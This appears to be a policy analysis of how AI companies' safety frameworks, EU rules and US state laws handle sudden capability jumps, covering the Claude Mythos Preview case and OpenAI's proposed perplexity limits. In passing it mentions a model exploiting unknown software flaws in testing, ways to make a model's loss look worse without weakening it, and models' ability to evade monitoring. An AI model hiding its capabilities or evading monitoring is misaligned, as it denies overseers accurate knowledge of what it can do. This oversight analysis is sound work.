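OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, covers every frontier model before external release and minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable, so a jump between major versions should still lead to a review. OpenAI starts with automated tests, and a high enough score can lead to a slower study by experts. An internal safety group then advises on whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. The framework sets no fixed margin below either level.

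OpenAI has sometimes acted early anyway. In June 2025 it announced it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. The next month it applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. This provided a safety margin in practice, but it depended on OpenAI anticipating the change.

One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI research is for AI to produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. The second condition excludes one-off jumps, but it also delays detection of a lasting acceleration. For example, three months at five times the 2024 pace produces 15 months of progress at the old pace. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an agent better at research than the best human scientists.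 If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to specifying a safety margin. The company sets an alert threshold for its early-warning tests, chosen so that the alert comes before a model could reach a dangerous level between rounds of testing. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold, which is the clearest provision by any company for a change in the rate of progress. The framework does not give the size of the margin. If Google DeepMind bases it on expected growth, it will be large enough for ordinary progress but too small for most jumps.

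An alert leads to a response plan, which can range from further tests to a halt in deployment or development. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for the ability to help with cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, though the model had not reached the dangerous level.

### The European code and US state laws

The European Union's code of practice asks for more explicit forecasts than any of the three company frameworks. Companies that sign its safety chapter define risk tiers, with a safety margin, and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A full distribution would show how much probability a company gives to a jump, but a range of dates drawn around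 the trend would also satisfy the code and would leave out the possibility of a jump.

The code also requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If a model's risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, they must act before going further, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code.

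US state laws leave much more to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets no capability thresholds or margins of its own. The state can therefore enforce an allowance for jumps only if the developer wrote one into its framework, and a developer that promises less is less likely to break the law.

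The rest of the law mostly helps after a jump. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries could reveal a jump before release. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

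Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that may exclude some of the strongest models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than this in a single training run, often far less. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so his statement doesn't establish which models fall outside its law. But a compute threshold is a poor guard against jumps that come from better methods, because those methods can improve a model without bringing it closer to the threshold.

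### How Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented test of a framework against a real jump. According to Anthropic's system card, early signs in training suggested the model would have very strong general capabilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, which began on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after widespread internal use began.

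Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had been in force for five days. Because Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the policy required Anthropic to publish an analysis of how the new model changed its latest risk report. Anthropic did so and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

Anthropic's most important decision was to limit the model to selected partners because of its cyber abilities. According to the system card, this did not stem from the policy, which has no threshold for cyberattack. A wider margin on the policy's four thresholds therefore would not have changed that decision. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have cyber thresholds and would at least have required an assessment of the ability that jumped.

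The 24-hour review was a useful precaution because Anthropic acted on signs from training instead of waiting for a finished model. But one day is very little time to study a model several months ahead of trend.

### Using the slope as an alarm

One way to meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Growth of ninefold a year, for example, would have to rise to 81-fold. A one-off jump would meet this condition by itself only if it were worth a full year of progress at the earlier pace, and Mythos Preview's jump was worth about five months. The rule is therefore designed to detect a faster trend, and most one-off jumps should not trigger it.

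In April, the jump looked like a change of slope because the trend was fitted over a short window, and the fitted ratio was more than twice what the rule requires. Anthropic still put the model below the threshold because it attributed the gains to human research, though it was less confident than for any earlier model. The pace returned to roughly its old level over the summer, which supported that decision. The apparent change of slope was a false alarm, and Anthropic avoided acting on it only because it investigated the cause.

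*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that model to be below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The policy allows both conclusions because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Counting the forecast meant the threshold was met earlier, which gives a developer more time to prepare if safeguards take months to build.

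The cause is still in dispute. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. If so, its rate of improvement could have doubled without AI automating research, and there would be less reason to expect further acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle this from METR's assessment, which is heavily redacted.

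The rule also depends on which past pace counts as the baseline. If the baseline is time horizons doubling every seven months, twice that pace is a doubling every three and a half months, and METR's November figure of 3.6 months almost meets it. But horizons had already been doubling every 118 days since 2024. Twice that pace is a doubling about every two months, and the November figure falls well short of it. Anthropic uses the fastest extended pace it saw without significant help from AI, so it has to decide when that help became significant.

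Meeting the threshold brings outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model, and the two promises to delay can then apply, but development does not automatically stop. Anthropic has since gone further by choice. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* the same day, proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

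Pausing a release gives defenders and safety teams time, but it does not slow development inside the company. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest general release. When the pause ends, the public may see a jump that Anthropic's staff saw as several smaller steps.

### The argument over flexible thresholds

Anthropic gives three reasons for moving away from fixed rules. Tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or flag a model long before it is dangerous. The most accurate tests change too often for a board to approve each one beforehand. And if one careful company pauses alone, Anthropic argues, less careful ones will determine the pace of AI development. The Mythos Preview case supports the point about tests, since no rule written in advance covered the ability that turned out to matter.

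The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken a flexible commitment. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a limit on a concrete metric. Anthropic, for example, clarified its threshold for doubled progress in April 2026 and revised it again in July, and concedes that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that this balance might continue, so it need not lead to further acceleration. METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, so Anthropic may have been very close to the threshold when it revised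 the definition.

Flexible rules are more useful against a jump in an unexpected skill, while fixed rules are better against under-extrapolation and changes of slope, because a company then has time to explain away each new result. A framework could use both, with fixed triggers for testing and publication and more discretion over the response. A fixed gain on a capability index, or a fixed number of weeks of internal use, could replace the old compute rules, which would no longer work well as triggers.

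### The proposal to limit perplexity

Every threshold so far requires someone to name the dangerous ability in advance or to measure the speed of progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits that require neither. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss, and agree on shared safety limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

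Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rises only from 49.7% to 50.7% across this range. OpenAI's models would have taken about 11 months to cross it at their 2022 to 2025 pace,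 and would take less than seven weeks at their pace since February 2026.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity of each token. Using 30% more tokens for the same text would reduce a loss of 0.70 per token to 0.54, even though the model predicts the text no better. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of documents would remove most of this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

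Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and agreed that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives the details.

The most serious is that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later.

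| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 is more capable. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, which equals almost 14 months of progress at the pace of Anthropic's models before Mythos Preview. OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o, so by that measure o1 was roughly seven months ahead of trend, even though loss had barely changed.

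Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks have already contributed to some recent incidents. In addition to loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

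### Whether a smooth measure can limit sudden gains

OpenAI's history suggests that a limit on perplexity alone would allow large capability jumps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

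The two measures have also diverged in the other direction. Two indices of capability show no break in trend to match the recent acceleration in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing many output tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning could therefore become much more capable at the same perplexity, and an improvement in perplexity could add less capability than expected.

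Even within pre-training, a large gain in one skill can lower the average loss by as little as 0.00001, as in the earlier example. Pachocki's window of 0.02 could fit about 2,000 such gains, and the average loss would not show whether any of them helped with a cyberattack.

A perplexity limit can be useful even if it doesn't predict which skills will appear. It keeps pre-trained models within a range that developers have already tested, so most of the remaining surprises would have to come from later training and better tools. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal on balance for similar reasons, although they prefer other ways of slowing progress. They think it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on the capability of finished models would also be needed.

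The limit could also cause a jump when it ends. Researchers would keep finding better methods while it was in force, and once it ended, a company could use them all and return quickly to something near the old trend. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused progress an overhang. OpenAI may already have had one by accident. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the sudden fall in the loss of OpenAI's models this year came from fixing long-standing problems with pre-training and applying two years of research at once. The forum user gw does not claim to know this, but treats it as the default explanation.

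Developers could reduce the danger by lifting a limit in small steps and testing finished models for dangerous abilities at each step. At the current pace, though, a step of 0.02 would leave less than seven weeks for those tests unless the agreement also set a minimum time between steps.
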